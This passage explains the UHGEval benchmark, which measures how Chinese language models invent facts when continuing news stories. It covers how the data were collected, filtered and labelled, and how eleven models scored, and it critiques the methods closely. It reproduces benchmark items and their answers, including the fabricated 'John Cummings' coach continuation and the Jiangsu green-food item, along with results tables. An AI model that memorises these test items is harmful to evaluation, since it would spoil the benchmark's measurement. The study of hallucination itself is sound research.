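# Measuring hallucination by having Chinese language models continue news stories: UHGEval and related benchmarks

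## What it means for a model to hallucinate when it continues a news story

UHGEval (Unconstrained Hallucination Generation Evaluation) is a Chinese-language benchmark for the false and unfounded statements that large language models produce when they write freely. To build it, researchers gave models the opening of a real Chinese news article, had them continue it, and marked the words the models had made up. Liang, Song and colleagues (2023) collected more than 5,000 of these continuations.

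The eleven authors came from the School of Information at Renmin University of China in Beijing, the Institute for Advanced Algorithms Research in Shanghai, and a state laboratory for media technology that belongs to China's official news agency, Xinhua. Liang and colleagues first posted the paper in November 2023 and published the peer-reviewed version in August 2024 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in Bangkok. The institute and the Xinhua laboratory also develop Xinyu, a family of news-writing models. Two Xinyu models were among the eleven systems tested, so the benchmark's builders had some stake in the results.

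### How a model continues a text

During training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it, as the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes. To produce text, the software repeatedly picks a likely next token and adds it to the end. A continuation is the text a model writes this way when given the opening of an article.

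A likely word isn't necessarily a true one. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) illustrates this with the word "tuna", after which "sandwich" and "salad" are both good predictions, whatever the writer had in mind. The gap between likely and true is wider in news. A match report that has just described a team's poor prospects will very often go on to a comment from the coach, which needs a name and a quotation. Thousands of similar reports make the form of that sentence easy to predict, but they don't help with the name.

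For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a statistical reason to expect invention. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Nobody can work out a birthday from other facts about a person, and for each right date there are 364 wrong ones. Their argument starts from the idea that writing valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them, since any language model can also serve as a judge: one simply checks whether it assigns a statement a high or a low probability. From this they derive, approximately,

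(error rate when generating) ≥ 2 × (error rate when judging validity),

where the judging is done on an even mixture of valid statements and random errors. The correction terms are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. One consequence concerns rare facts. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a model fresh from its first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

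The name of a foreign club's coach or the score of a group match is a similar kind of fact. A new quotation is harder to get right, because a model could have learned it only if the training text included that article or another report of the same remarks. The bound does not carry over to UHGEval as a number, because it describes models before the later training that turns them into chat assistants, and Liang and colleagues tested chat models. Kalai and colleagues think models still invent facts after that training because most tests give credit for a lucky guess and none for "I don't know". They also warn against blaming word-by-word prediction itself, because in their analysis the errors come from fitting a model to the distribution of language, by whatever method.

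### Contradicted, unsupported, false

Hallucination is generated content that is unsupported or that conflicts with the input, the model's own earlier text or the facts. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey in circulation since 2023, distinguishes these three kinds of conflict, and Liang and colleagues followed it. A summary that renames the user's friend Hill as Lucas conflicts with the input. A passage that first names Adam Silver as commissioner of the NBA and later names Stern conflicts with itself. Text that names the wrong mother for a Portuguese king conflicts with the facts.

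Researchers disagree about the last part of the definition, content that nothing supports. Zhang and colleagues count all unverifiable content as hallucination to keep the standard clear, and acknowledge that others would not.

The natural way to check a news continuation is to compare it with the reference text, which is the part of the real article that follows the opening given to the model. A claim is unsupported if the reference text does not confirm it, though it may still be true.

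An example from UHGEval's prompts shows how much these judgements can differ. On 4 March 2015 Wang Dong, a Xinhua reporter in Berlin, wrote that the basketball club Alba Berlin had beaten Žalgiris Kaunas of Lithuania 80–72 at home. Alba stood fifth in its European group, with four wins and five defeats, and its chances of qualifying looked poor. In the fabricated continuation, a head coach named "John Cummings" concedes that the ranking is not ideal and promises that the team will fight for every match. In the real next sentence, Wang wrote that the league usually plays on Thursdays and Fridays and that this match took place a day early.

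Alba's head coach that season was Saša Obradović, so the name is false. But neither Wang's opening nor his next sentence mentions a coach, so a checker who had only those lines could only call the name "unsupported". The fabricated sentence also says that the ranking was disappointing, which follows from the opening, and that the coach promised to fight on. Almost any coach might have said that that evening, but the checker couldn't tell from those lines whether this one did.

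The table below compares four possible statements with Wang's opening and his next sentence. Only the one about Cummings comes from UHGEval.

| Statement in a continuation | Against Wang's lines | In the world |
|---|---|---|
| Alba's head coach is John Cummings | Unsupported | False |
| Alba's head coach is Saša Obradović | Unsupported | True |
| Alba lost to Žalgiris | Contradicted | False |
| Alba has won four of its nine matches | Supported | True |

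A statement can also contradict its source and be true. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) imagine a model given a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Researchers who work on summaries would call that a hallucination, but those who work on factual questions would not.

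The distinction between contradicted and unsupported text predates chatbots. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez, Narayan and colleagues asked trained annotators to mark hallucinations in one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. They called a span intrinsic if it misrepresented material in the article, and extrinsic if it added material that a reader could not infer from the article. One article about the race for mayor of London never gave the year of the election. A model's summary and the BBC journalist's own summary both correctly added "2016", so both contained extrinsic hallucinations by this definition. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) notes that a correct addition like this may improve a summary.

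Unsupported text was rarely true by luck in the systems of 2020. Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. This is some reason to be suspicious of unsupported text, but the models they tested were older and much weaker, and had the whole article available to them.

The difference in task matters more than the difference in age. A summarising model has the source in its input and can be expected to stay faithful to it. A model continuing a news story receives only the opening and never sees the reference text used to check its output. Maynez and colleagues remarked that open-ended continuation "requires the model to hallucinate text", since the task is to add new text. If every addition counted as a hallucination, even a faultless continuation would count as one.

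Liu and colleagues define hallucination precisely. An evaluator must choose a reference world (what counts as true), a view (which part of that world the model can see) and a policy for settling conflicts between sources. Each claim in the output is then true, false or unknown, and the output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. Unknown claims, which nobody can evaluate, do not count against the model. Under this definition, the name Cummings is a hallucination if the reference world includes the club's actual staff. If the continuation attributed the same promise to Obradović, the claim would be unknown without further evidence, whereas Zhang and colleagues' rule would count it as a hallucination.

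UHGEval applies more than one of these standards. Its test prompts require a model to judge whether a continuation is realistic (in the Chinese, whether it accords with reality), and the worked answer rejects Cummings on the ground that no such person exists. That is a claim about the world, though an overstated one, since there are surely people called John Cummings, even if none of them was coaching Alba. An item about Jiangsu province uses a different standard. A model continued a report on an award for popular green foods by calling Jiangsu one of the country's most developed provinces for producing them. The word "developed" is labelled "unreasonable" because no factual evidence proves the claim, which does not show that the claim is false. A model that later judged the sentence realistic could therefore be marked wrong even if the claim is true.

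*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) separates factuality from hallucination and says that the choice of definition "directly shapes what a benchmark measures". It treats factuality as something that needs an outside authority, and hallucination as a mismatch with the evidence the model was supposed to use. For a news continuation, that evidence is the opening alone. By this definition, the Cummings example would be a factual error but not a hallucination, which most readers would find odd. UHGEval's broader usage is easier to defend in ordinary language, but it puts false claims and merely unconfirmed ones under one label.

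### Free writing and errors made to order

The "unconstrained" in the benchmark's name means that the model writes freely, without being told to make errors or what kind to make. An induced hallucination is an error produced deliberately, by prompting a model to be wrong or by altering a true text. Liang and colleagues give an English-language example of each method: HaluEval prompted a model to answer as if it had misunderstood the question, and HaDes changed words in correct passages.

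UHGEval objects that when a person or a second program plants errors in a text, nobody can tell whether a model would ever make them unprompted. It also argues that freely written text has a practical advantage. If researchers know which model wrote a sentence, they can compare its internal states at the invented words with its states at the accurate ones, which they can't do with altered text. UHGEval counts only two earlier benchmarks that used freely generated errors, both in English, and one of them is the set of BBC summaries.

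The argument is plausible, but Liang and colleagues did not test it. They concede in their discussion of limitations that showing a real difference between free and induced errors would require an empirical comparison, which they leave to future work.

UHGEval uses the collected material in three tests. In the discriminative test, the model sees one continuation, or one keyword from it such as "John Cummings", and judges whether it is realistic. In the selective test, it sees a real and a hallucinated continuation, such as Wang's sentence about the calendar and the one about Cummings, and picks the more accurate. In the generative test, the model writes its own continuation, which is scored against the reference text. Only this last test examines the model's own writing, since the other two measure whether it can recognise hallucinations in text it didn't write. Liang and colleagues admit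 that using those two as evidence of reliable writing assumes that models better at recognising hallucinations also produce fewer of them.

### Why Chinese, and why news

Most hallucination benchmarks in 2023 were in English. Liang and colleagues knew of only two in Chinese, ChineseFactEval with 125 questions and HalluQA with 450, and both ask questions instead of supplying texts to continue. Liang and colleagues also argue that the Chinese language makes evaluation harder. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so software must split the text into words before it can compare a keyword in a continuation with a keyword in an article. They don't measure how much difficulty this adds, so the shortage of test material is the stronger reason for a new Chinese benchmark.

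UHGEval gives three reasons for choosing news, including that news tolerates very little error and that journalists have to spend time checking and correcting fabricated passages. This describes the profession well, but a reporter who asks a model for help would normally supply notes, and UHGEval's models had none. The benchmark therefore shows what models invent when they lack the facts, rather than how faithfully they write up facts they have been given.

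News also covers sport, finance, medicine, technology and many other subjects, so a single source yields many kinds of text. The remaining reason is that developers commonly train models on news articles, so every model probably had some reporting from the period in its training text. Liang and colleagues take this as a guarantee of fairness between the models they compare, which goes too far because the models may not have been trained on the same articles equally often. A model trained on Wang's report could continue it partly from memory, giving it an advantage over a model that wasn't.

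## How UHGEval collected and labelled fabricated news text

Liang and colleagues collected articles published between January 2015 and January 2017 on leading Chinese news websites. They deliberately chose these over newer articles because the training data of Chinese models in 2023 probably covered the main events of those two years, giving the models some chance of continuing the stories truthfully. A benchmark built on the previous week's news would mostly have measured guesses about events missing from that data.

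From these articles the researchers produced 5,141 labelled continuations, discarding material at every stage. An appendix to the paper gives the counts.

| Stage | Items left | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Original articles | 737,766 | |
| Articles of suitable length and type | 25,005 | 3.4% |
| Articles with a usable continuation | 17,503 | 70.0% |
| Continuations in which GPT-4 found a hallucination | 8,314 | 47.5% |
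| Continuations that human annotators confirmed | 5,141 | 61.8% |

The paper's main text reports 17,714 candidate continuations, but its appendix reports 17,503. Liang and colleagues don't explain the difference, which is about 1% and too small to change any conclusion. The percentages here use the appendix's figure because it belongs to a complete series.

### The articles and their openings

The first cut was the largest, removing 97% of the collection. In the November 2023 version of the paper, Liang and colleagues say they kept articles with a body of 630 to 870 Chinese characters and an opening of 80 to 120 characters in two to five sentences. They considered these lengths typical of the collection and short enough not to overburden the annotators. They describe the removed articles as outliers in length, news type and similar respects, but such a large share of the collection can't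 all be outliers. They also mention random sampling, which may account for part of the drop. The remaining articles are short news reports, so the dataset can't be used to test how models continue a long feature or an investigation.

Liang and colleagues sorted the articles into four types by subject. Number-intensive news (sport, the economy and markets) made up 43.34% of the collected articles, document-intensive news (politics, law, the military and education) 27.52%, and knowledge-intensive news (science, technology and healthcare) 6.55%. The remaining 22.59% was general news, which included society, culture, entertainment, weather, disasters and accidents. They expected errors to differ by subject. A model might invent or slightly alter figures in a sports report, make up a policy document in political news, and reason badly or recall a wrong fact in science news. General news served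 as a control.

They then divided each article into an opening and the remainder, which is the reference text for checking. The first sentences of the remainder also serve as the truthful continuation in the selective test. In the finished dataset, an opening averages slightly more than 100 characters and a reference text about 630, so a model receives roughly a seventh of the article before it has to write.

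The researchers planned to have five Chinese chat models continue each opening: ChatGLM2-6B from Tsinghua University, Baichuan2-13B from Baichuan, Qwen-14B from Alibaba, InternLM-20B from Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Xinyu-7B, one of the team's own models. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training. The researchers entered the opening without instructions restricting the content.

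UHGEval also set the temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely tokens, to its neutral value of 1.0 when generating the dataset. The later tests used 0.1, which keeps a model close to its most likely tokens, so some of the fabrications in the dataset might not have appeared at that setting.

This stage removed 7,502 articles whose continuations were unsuitable, for instance too short or with too few keywords. The continuations in the finished dataset average about 46 characters, which is one or two sentences.

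### Choosing one continuation in five

Five continuations for each of 25,005 articles made about 125,000 texts. Liang and colleagues judged that having people annotate them all would cost too much and that GPT-4 alone might be too inaccurate, so they used a ranking rule to choose one continuation per article before labelling began.

The rule has two steps. A reward model (a model trained to grade text) from the Institute for Advanced Algorithms Research scores the five candidates for fluency, and the three most fluent go forward. Of those three, the rule selects the one with the lowest keyword precision, or kwPrec, a measure that the researchers devised. They define it in words, which amount to

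kwPrec = (keywords of the continuation that appear in the reference text) ÷ (all keywords of the continuation).

GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, extracts the keywords. It is prompted to list the important phrases in a sentence, one per line, and a keyword can be a single word, a figure or a longer phrase. The keywords in the prompt's example, which comes from a report on investment funds, include "combined issuance share" and "871.989 billion". The researchers preferred kwPrec to BLEU and ROUGE, two older measures of the overlap between texts, because they believed keywords reflect the facts in a sentence more than its wording.

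The table below uses invented scores to show the rule at work on one article.

| Candidate | Fluency score | kwPrec | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 70% | Passes on fluency, loses to C |
| B | 0.88 | 50% | Passes on fluency, loses to C |
| C | 0.81 | 30% | Selected |
| D | 0.64 | 10% | Fails on fluency |
| E | 0.40 | 0% | Fails on fluency |

Candidate C ranks third of five on both measures, which is the worst possible case, as Liang and colleagues point out. The selected text is always among the three most fluent, and only the two discarded texts can have a lower kwPrec.

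The rule treats low overlap with the article as a sign of hallucination, which is reasonable for a first sorting but introduces a bias. In the Alba Berlin story, a continuation that named the real coach, Saša Obradović, would score no better than one that named John Cummings, because neither name appears in Wang Dong's next sentence. A false statement that reuses the article's words, however, scores well. Suppose a model had written that Alba lost to Kaunas, and GPT-3.5-Turbo had extracted "Alba", "lost" and "Kaunas". Wang's next sentence mentions both teams, so two of the three keywords match and kwPrec is 67%. The rule would probably select a continuation with more new material instead, even though this one gets the result of the match wrong. UHGEval's data therefore favour additions to the article over contradictions of it, and can't be used to estimate how common each kind is when models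 write freely.

### Why the data give no rate of hallucination

All 5,141 continuations in the dataset contain a confirmed hallucination. They make up 29.4% of the 17,503 candidates and about 4% of the roughly 125,000 continuations that the models should have written. None of these percentages, including the 100% within the dataset, is a hallucination rate, meaning the share of continuations in which a model made something up.

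The main obstacle is the ranking rule, which Liang and colleagues say is meant to filter out continuations that are "too conservative (lacking any hallucinated content)". Every candidate that reached GPT-4 had already been selected for having the least in common with the article.

A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that each continuation has an 11% chance of containing a hallucination, independently of the others, and that the rule always finds a hallucinated one if the three fluent candidates include any. The chance that the selected candidate contains a hallucination is then

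1 − (1 − 0.11)³ ≈ 29.5%,

which is almost exactly the share of candidates that ended up in the dataset. If the rule did no better than a random choice, the same share would point to a rate of 29%. The counts fit both cases equally well, because nobody labelled a random sample of continuations to show how good the rule is.

Later steps distort the figure in the opposite direction. Before the human check, the researchers removed 9,189 candidates that GPT-4 had judged free of hallucination, so any hallucinations it missed were not counted. The annotators then removed another 3,173. Some of these contained no hallucination that they could verify. Others had problems such as repeating earlier text or turning from news into a reading-comprehension exercise, and may still have contained inventions. The published counts don't show whether the true rate is higher or lower than 29%.

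This is not a defect in a benchmark that tests whether models recognise hallucinations. Such a test needs fluent texts with known errors, and many continuations in a random sample would have had no errors.

### How GPT-4 and the annotators labelled a text

The labels apply to keywords. GPT-4-0613, the June 2023 version of OpenAI's model, compared each keyword that GPT-3.5-Turbo had extracted with the original article. It marked each one "reasonable" or "unreasonable" and gave a reason for each "unreasonable" label. Annotators then checked each label and any reason against the article, and only items they accepted entered the dataset.

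They rejected 38% of the items that GPT-4 had flagged. This figure includes the repetitive and off-genre texts, which Liang and colleagues don't report separately, so it is not GPT-4's rate of false alarms.

The Jiangsu green-food item, number num_000432, starts from a story that Li Xiang, a Xinhua reporter in Nanjing, wrote on 11 February 2015. Li reported that Jiangsu had announced the results of its first selection of consumers' favourite green foods, and that a hundred foods, including Laoshan honey, had won the title. InternLM-20B continued the story with a single sentence describing Jiangsu as "one of the most developed provinces in the country" for green food production. In the original, Li wrote next that 61 of the winning producers had signed an integrity pact and formed an alliance. The article then describes this as an important step by Jiangsu to ensure food safety and promote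 green food production.

GPT-3.5-Turbo extracted six keywords from the model's sentence.

| Keyword | Listed as appearing in the reference text | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Jiangsu | Yes | Reasonable |
| national (in the English sentence, "in the country") | Yes | Reasonable |
| green food production | Yes | Reasonable |
| developed | No | Unreasonable |
| province | No | Reasonable |
| one of | No | Unreasonable |

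Three of the six keywords appear in the reference text, so kwPrec is 3/6, or 50%. Two of the six are labelled "unreasonable", so the share of hallucinated keywords is 33%. The record doesn't list "province" as appearing in the reference text, so kwPrec counts it as a sign of invention even though it is a correct description. GPT-4 sensibly accepted the word, since Jiangsu is a province.

The score also depends on how GPT-3.5-Turbo splits the sentence into keywords. If it had returned "developed province" as one phrase, the sentence would have had five keywords and kwPrec would have risen to 60%, though the sentence's claims would be the same. This affects the ranking only when two candidates have close scores, but close scores must be common when a sentence has six or eight keywords.

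GPT-4 rejected both keywords for lack of evidence, so the labels mark the claim as unsupported rather than false. Its output for "developed" also described Jiangsu as certainly active in producing and promoting green food. A report about an award ceremony need not rank the provinces, so the lack of a ranking is little evidence of whether Jiangsu would rank high. "Green food" is an official certification in China, and counting the certified products in each province would test the sentence better than checking it against Li's article.

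Labelling the model's sentence "unreasonable" is fair by newsroom standards. An editor at Xinhua would want a source for it, and would be right to cut it if none turned up. One of the annotators, who had a background in journalism, stressed to the team that news writing depends on adding facts. By that standard the sentence is a poor continuation, because it adds a flattering generality where the reporter had a pact, an alliance and a number.

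### Marking as few words as possible

Labelling single words is ambiguous in a way that labelling whole sentences isn't, because when two words don't fit together, either one could be the mistake. Liang and colleagues give the example "The rainbow is black". One annotator might mark "black", since rainbows are colourful, and another might mark "rainbow", since people usually call the night black.

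They call their answer the Least Hallucination Principle. Annotators should mark the smallest group of words whose replacement makes the sentence reasonable. If W is the set of keywords in the sentence and w the group to be marked, the principle is

minimise |w|, subject to w ⊂ W, w′ = correct(w) and hallucinated(W − w + w′) = false.

Here |w| is the number of words in the group, and correct(w) replaces them with words that fit. The last condition requires the sentence to be free of hallucination after w′ replaces w.

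UHGEval gives the example of a sentence that calls Journey to the West "an American novel" and also counts it among the Four Great Classics. In fact the book is Chinese, and the Four Great Classics are a group of famous Chinese novels that includes it. Changing "American" to "Chinese" corrects the sentence, while keeping "American" would require changing both the title and the phrase about the classics. The annotator marks "American" because correcting that word requires fewer replacements.

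The principle works well here because three parts of the sentence agree and one conflicts with them. It doesn't settle the rainbow example, because a single replacement of either "black" or "rainbow" would repair that sentence. Two annotators could both follow the principle and still mark different words. News is full of short statements that link one subject to one property, and these will often have the same problem. For example, if a report gives the wrong score for a match, that score may still be right for another pair of teams. Most people would mark the score because the article is about the two teams named, but they would be relying on common sense, not the principle.

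The Jiangsu record has two marked words, "one of" and "developed". By the principle, both marks are correct only if no single replacement could repair the sentence, but replacing "developed" with "active" probably would. The sentence would then describe Jiangsu as one of the most active provinces in the country for green food production, and according to GPT-4's own explanation, Jiangsu is active in that field. Changing "one of" alone would not help, because without it the sentence would make Jiangsu the most developed province of all, which is a stronger claim than the original. If an annotator accepts the version with "active", the smallest group is "developed" alone, and the mark on "one of" is unnecessary.

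A stricter annotator could object that "one of the most active" also lacks evidence, because the article doesn't compare Jiangsu with other provinces. The unsupported word would then be "most" (最 in the Chinese sentence), which turns a description into a ranking. But GPT-3.5-Turbo didn't extract 最 as a keyword, and annotators can apply the principle only to extracted keywords, so the word has no label.

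Unsupported claims also make the rule harder to apply. The right replacement in the sentence about Journey to the West is common knowledge. But an annotator who has only the article doesn't know how Jiangsu province ranks, and can repair that sentence only by weakening it until the article supports it. There are many ways to do that, and they don't all change the same number of words.

Liang and colleagues chose this record as an illustration, and one record can't show how often annotators departed from the principle. It does give a reason to treat the number of marked words in an item as approximate. The labels show more reliably that an item contains some doubtful material than which two of its eight keywords are doubtful.

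### Differences between kinds of news

Across the dataset, GPT-3.5-Turbo found about eight keywords in a continuation, and the final labels mark two or slightly more of them as hallucinated.

| News type | Items | Hallucinated keywords per item | All keywords per item | Share hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number-intensive | 2,431 | 2.54 | 8.07 | 31.44% |
| General | 1,148 | 2.12 | 8.17 | 26.00% |
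| Document-intensive | 1,242 | 2.15 | 8.43 | 25.47% |
| Knowledge-intensive | 320 | 1.99 | 8.09 | 24.61% |

These shares describe continuations already known to contain a hallucination. Each has at least one marked keyword out of about eight, so the share could hardly fall below 12% for any type, even if the models rarely hallucinated. For the same reason, 31.44% doesn't mean models invent almost a third of what they write about sport and business.

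The differences between types are more informative than the level. Number-intensive news differs from the other three types by about half a keyword per item, while those three are close together. Its share also rose from 43.34% of the collected articles to 47.29% of the dataset, while the share of document-intensive news fell from 27.52% to 24.16%. If the candidates had the same mix of types as the collected articles, about 32% of number-intensive candidates survived into the final dataset, against 29% for general, 28% for knowledge-intensive and 26% for document-intensive news. Liang and colleagues also found higher survival for number-intensive and general news, and suggest reading survival as the likelihood of hallucination in each category.

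That reading fits UHGEval's expectation that models would make up figures. It is plausible because a figure such as 6:3 or 0.09% is hard to remember and easy to replace with another. But wrong figures are also easier to catch. If a model writes that a team won 6:3 and the article gives 5:2, GPT-4 and the annotator can both easily see the conflict. They may miss an invented remark by a spokesperson because nothing in the article contradicts it. The gap could partly reflect how easily wrong figures are noticed, and the labels alone can't separate this from how often models produce them.

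The words that annotators confirmed as hallucinated also differ by type of news. They include "social media" and "friendship" in general news, "president" and "spokesperson" in document-intensive news, and "key technology" and the stock phrase "according to incomplete statistics" in knowledge-intensive news. That last phrase can hardly be false in itself, but it becomes a fabrication when a model uses it to introduce a figure that nobody compiled. The label for words like these depends on the sentence around them, which is another reason not to treat the keyword counts as counts of separate false facts.

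The sorting of articles into types is rough. The Jiangsu article's headline is tagged "Society", which the paper places under general news, but the record lists the article as number-intensive. The model's sentence contains no figures. A few misclassified articles would not explain the gap between the types, but they would make it less distinct.

### Two-thirds of the text came from one model

Liang and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks, including HaluEval, for taking all their hallucinated text from a single model. They used five models with different designs and training texts to avoid that bias. However, Baichuan wrote 3,425 of the 5,141 items in the finished dataset, or 66.62%. InternLM wrote 487, Qwen 478, Xinyu 424 and ChatGLM 327.

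The researchers call this an oversight. At first they used five instances of Baichuan to write all the candidates for an article, because Baichuan was better at following instructions. This is an odd reason, since the text was written without restrictive instructions, though the models presumably still needed some request to continue the article. They added the other four models later, so the paper's main account, in which five different models continue every article, is accurate only for the later batch.

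UHGEval doesn't give the size of the earlier batch, but a rough estimate is possible. The other four models contributed 429 items each on average. If Baichuan contributed about as many to the later batch, then around 3,000 items, well over half of the dataset, come from the earlier batch, when it was the only model generating text. Baichuan's large share is therefore not evidence that it hallucinates more than the others.

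To check whether the imbalance affected their results, Liang and colleagues built a balanced set of 1,635 items by randomly drawing 327, the number ChatGLM had, from each model's output. They had kept every answer from the original experiments, so they could recompute the accuracy of all eleven tested models without running them again. They did this for the selective test and for both the single-keyword and whole-continuation forms of the discriminative test. The generative test doesn't use the hallucinated texts, so the imbalance can't affect it.

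On average, accuracy was 1.47 percentage points higher on the balanced set (standard deviation 1.50), and models moved 0.6 places in the rankings. The changes in order were swaps between closely ranked models. The researchers conclude that the imbalance has an insignificant effect.

That conclusion is fair for the rankings but less secure for the scores themselves. Of the 33 accuracy figures, 27 went up, including all eleven for judging whole continuations, and one model gained almost five points in the selective test. With 1,635 items, chance alone would move an accuracy near 50% by a little over one point, so many of the individual changes are not meaningful. The consistent rise suggests that Baichuan's fabrications are harder to recognise than those of the other models. It doesn't prove this, because every model faced the same 1,635 items and a single draw of easier items could have raised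 all the scores together. Repeating the draw a few hundred times would have shown whether the rise persists, and would have taken little work because the answers were already stored.

Resampling can only give more weight to the texts that the other four models wrote later, and can't supply the ones they would have written for the early articles. The researchers also argue on intuitive grounds that the source of a hallucination shouldn't matter much, because all five models write Chinese and the annotators removed texts that strayed too far from the norm. If that is right, it weakens their earlier case for using five models.

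The imbalance helps with a planned comparison of a model's internal states at invented and accurate words, which needs many labelled sentences from the same model. Liang and colleagues point to an item, doc_000002, in which Baichuan2-13B wrote five hallucinated keywords, including "economic development", and six acceptable ones, including "China". The 3,425 items by Baichuan give them far more material than an even split would have. They describe the analysis as still in progress.

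## Testing whether models recognise fabricated continuations

UHGEval's discriminative and selective tests are closed-book. The prompt contains the headline, date and opening of a news story, followed by one or two continuations, but not the rest of the article, which GPT-4 and the annotators used to label the text. To recognise a fabrication, the model must rely on facts learned in training or on odd wording.

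### What the prompts ask

In the discriminative prompts, Liang and colleagues tell the model that it is a news worker at Xinhua and ask whether one keyword (the keyword test) or the whole continuation (the sentence test) is realistic. In the selective prompt, they ask which of two continuations, A and B, is more realistic and accurate. Each prompt includes three worked examples, the first of which is always the Alba Berlin story. The correct answer in that example is to reject "John Cummings" or, in the selective prompt, to choose Wang Dong's sentence about the league's calendar over the one about Cummings. The researchers left political stories out of the examples because of the model providers' content policies.

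UHGEval calls this method explainable prompting because it asks for a reason as well as an answer. The paper considers the reason essential, since a model that reasons poorly might otherwise guess from the examples. But in the paper's printed discriminative example, the verdict comes before the reason. A language model generates text in order, so a reason that follows the verdict can't improve it. The printed selective example gives no reason at all.

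Half of the test cases contain hallucinations, so a model that guesses or always gives the same answer scores about 50%. The keyword test uses about three keywords per item. These apparently all come from the fabricated continuation, with those labelled "reasonable" serving as the accurate half. The low temperature of 0.1 keeps a model's answers almost the same from run to run.

Nobody could expect a perfect score under these conditions. A well-read Chinese journalist might know who coached Alba Berlin in 2015, but would struggle to say whether Jiangsu was among the most developed provinces for green food. Liang and colleagues report no scores for people who answered without the article, so there is no human baseline for the models.

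### Scores close to guessing in 2023

The eleven models came out between March and November 2023. The table gives each model's accuracy and the number of items for which it produced a valid answer.

| Model | Keyword accuracy | Valid items | Sentence accuracy | Valid items | Selective accuracy | Valid items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT4-1106 | 69.48% | 4,189 | 57.38% | 4,903 | 60.35% | 4,752 |
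| Xinyu2-70B | 52.94% | 4,482 | 55.04% | 5,128 | 57.93% | 5,129 |
| GPT4-0613 | 70.04% | 4,100 | 57.42% | 5,024 | 55.20% | 5,047 |
| Qwen-14B | 52.86% | 4,478 | 50.58% | 5,130 | 54.74% | 5,130 |
| Baichuan2-53B | 52.13% | 1,656 | 50.81% | 1,478 | 54.67% | 4,443 |
| Aquila-34B | 53.62% | 3,719 | 49.86% | 5,009 | 54.29% | 4,319 |
| Xinyu-7B | 49.58% | 4,451 | 48.66% | 5,014 | 50.58% | 5,130 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 51.63% | 4,478 | 46.88% | 5,047 | 50.23% | 5,130 |
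| InternLM-20B | 50.92% | 4,388 | 51.01% | 5,130 | 49.43% | 5,130 |
| GPT3.5-Turbo | 53.72% | 4,183 | 50.02% | 5,039 | 49.03% | 5,103 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 50.80% | 4,289 | 43.87% | 5,130 | 43.59% | 5,130 |

On a test of about 5,000 items, random guessing scores within 1.4 points of 50% in 95% of cases. Six of the eleven models scored within that range on the sentence test, and four did on the selective test. On the keyword test, every model except the two versions of GPT-4 scored between 49.6% and 53.7%.

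Even the best selective score, GPT4-1106's 60.35%, reflects little knowledge. If a model knew the answer to a share k of the items and guessed the rest at random, its accuracy would be (1 + k) ÷ 2. A score of 60.35% gives a k of about 21%, so under this simple assumption GPT4-1106 recognised the real text in about a fifth of the pairs.

ChatGLM2-6B did worse than guessing. The standard error of a guessed score over 5,130 items is

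√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 5,130) ≈ 0.70 percentage points,

which puts 43.59% about nine standard errors below 50%. The model systematically chose the fabricated text. A habit of always answering "A" would not explain this unless the real continuation was in position A for only 44% of the items, which is very unlikely if the order was random. Its score for single sentences was equally low, so it also called fabricated continuations realistic more often than real ones. On the smaller set that Liang and colleagues balanced by source model, its selective score was 46.04%, still about three standard errors below 50%.

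The Alba Berlin pair suggests a reason. After a report of a team's poor prospects, a comment from the coach is a more obvious next sentence than a remark about the fixture calendar. A model that doesn't know the facts and goes by what usually comes next would choose the coach's comment. UHGEval probably contains many such pairs, because its ranking rule kept only the three most fluent of five candidates. Liang and colleagues also suggest that the fluency of the fabricated text misleads the models.

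Models may also be less likely to recognise fabrications they wrote themselves. Baichuan2-13B scored 46.88% on sentences in a dataset where Baichuan had written two-thirds of the fabrications, and 50.34% on the balanced set, where Baichuan had written a fifth. But GPT4-1106, which had written none of the texts, gained slightly more from the same change, so the figures don't show that Baichuan was worse at recognising its own fabrications.

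Xinyu2-70B came second in the selective test. Liang and colleagues take this as some confirmation that specialising models in news is useful, though the model is their own. It is also the largest of the Chinese models tested, and the smaller Xinyu-7B, which was also specially trained on news, scored no better than chance. Size may therefore explain the result as well as specialisation does. A model trained on a large Chinese news collection may also have seen some of the test articles, and could then recognise the real continuations from memory.

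### Two texts are easier than one

Seven of the eleven models scored higher in the selective test than on single sentences. Liang and colleagues conclude that a second text to compare makes the task easier, because the model needs to recall fewer facts. Some of this gain follows from the format alone. A pair gives the model two pieces of evidence for one decision, and signal detection theory, a mathematical account of such choices, predicts

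selective accuracy ≈ Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(sentence accuracy)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula assumes that the model doesn't lean towards either answer. For GPT4-1106, a sentence accuracy of 57.38% predicts a selective accuracy of 60.4%, and the model scored 60.35%. For Xinyu2-70B the prediction is 57.1% and the score 57.93%. Neither model needed any extra ability to do better with two texts.

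The older GPT4-0613 reached only 55.20% on the selective test, although its sentence score also predicts 60.4%. Liang and colleagues compare the two versions and see a "seesaw phenomenon", in which an update improved the selective score at the expense of the discriminative ones. But the discriminative scores fell by only 0.04 points on sentences and 0.56 on keywords, which could easily be due to chance. Only the selective gain of about five points is clearly real. A tendency to choose A over B regardless of the text could explain the older model's low selective score, but the published results aren't broken down by position.

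### Missing answers

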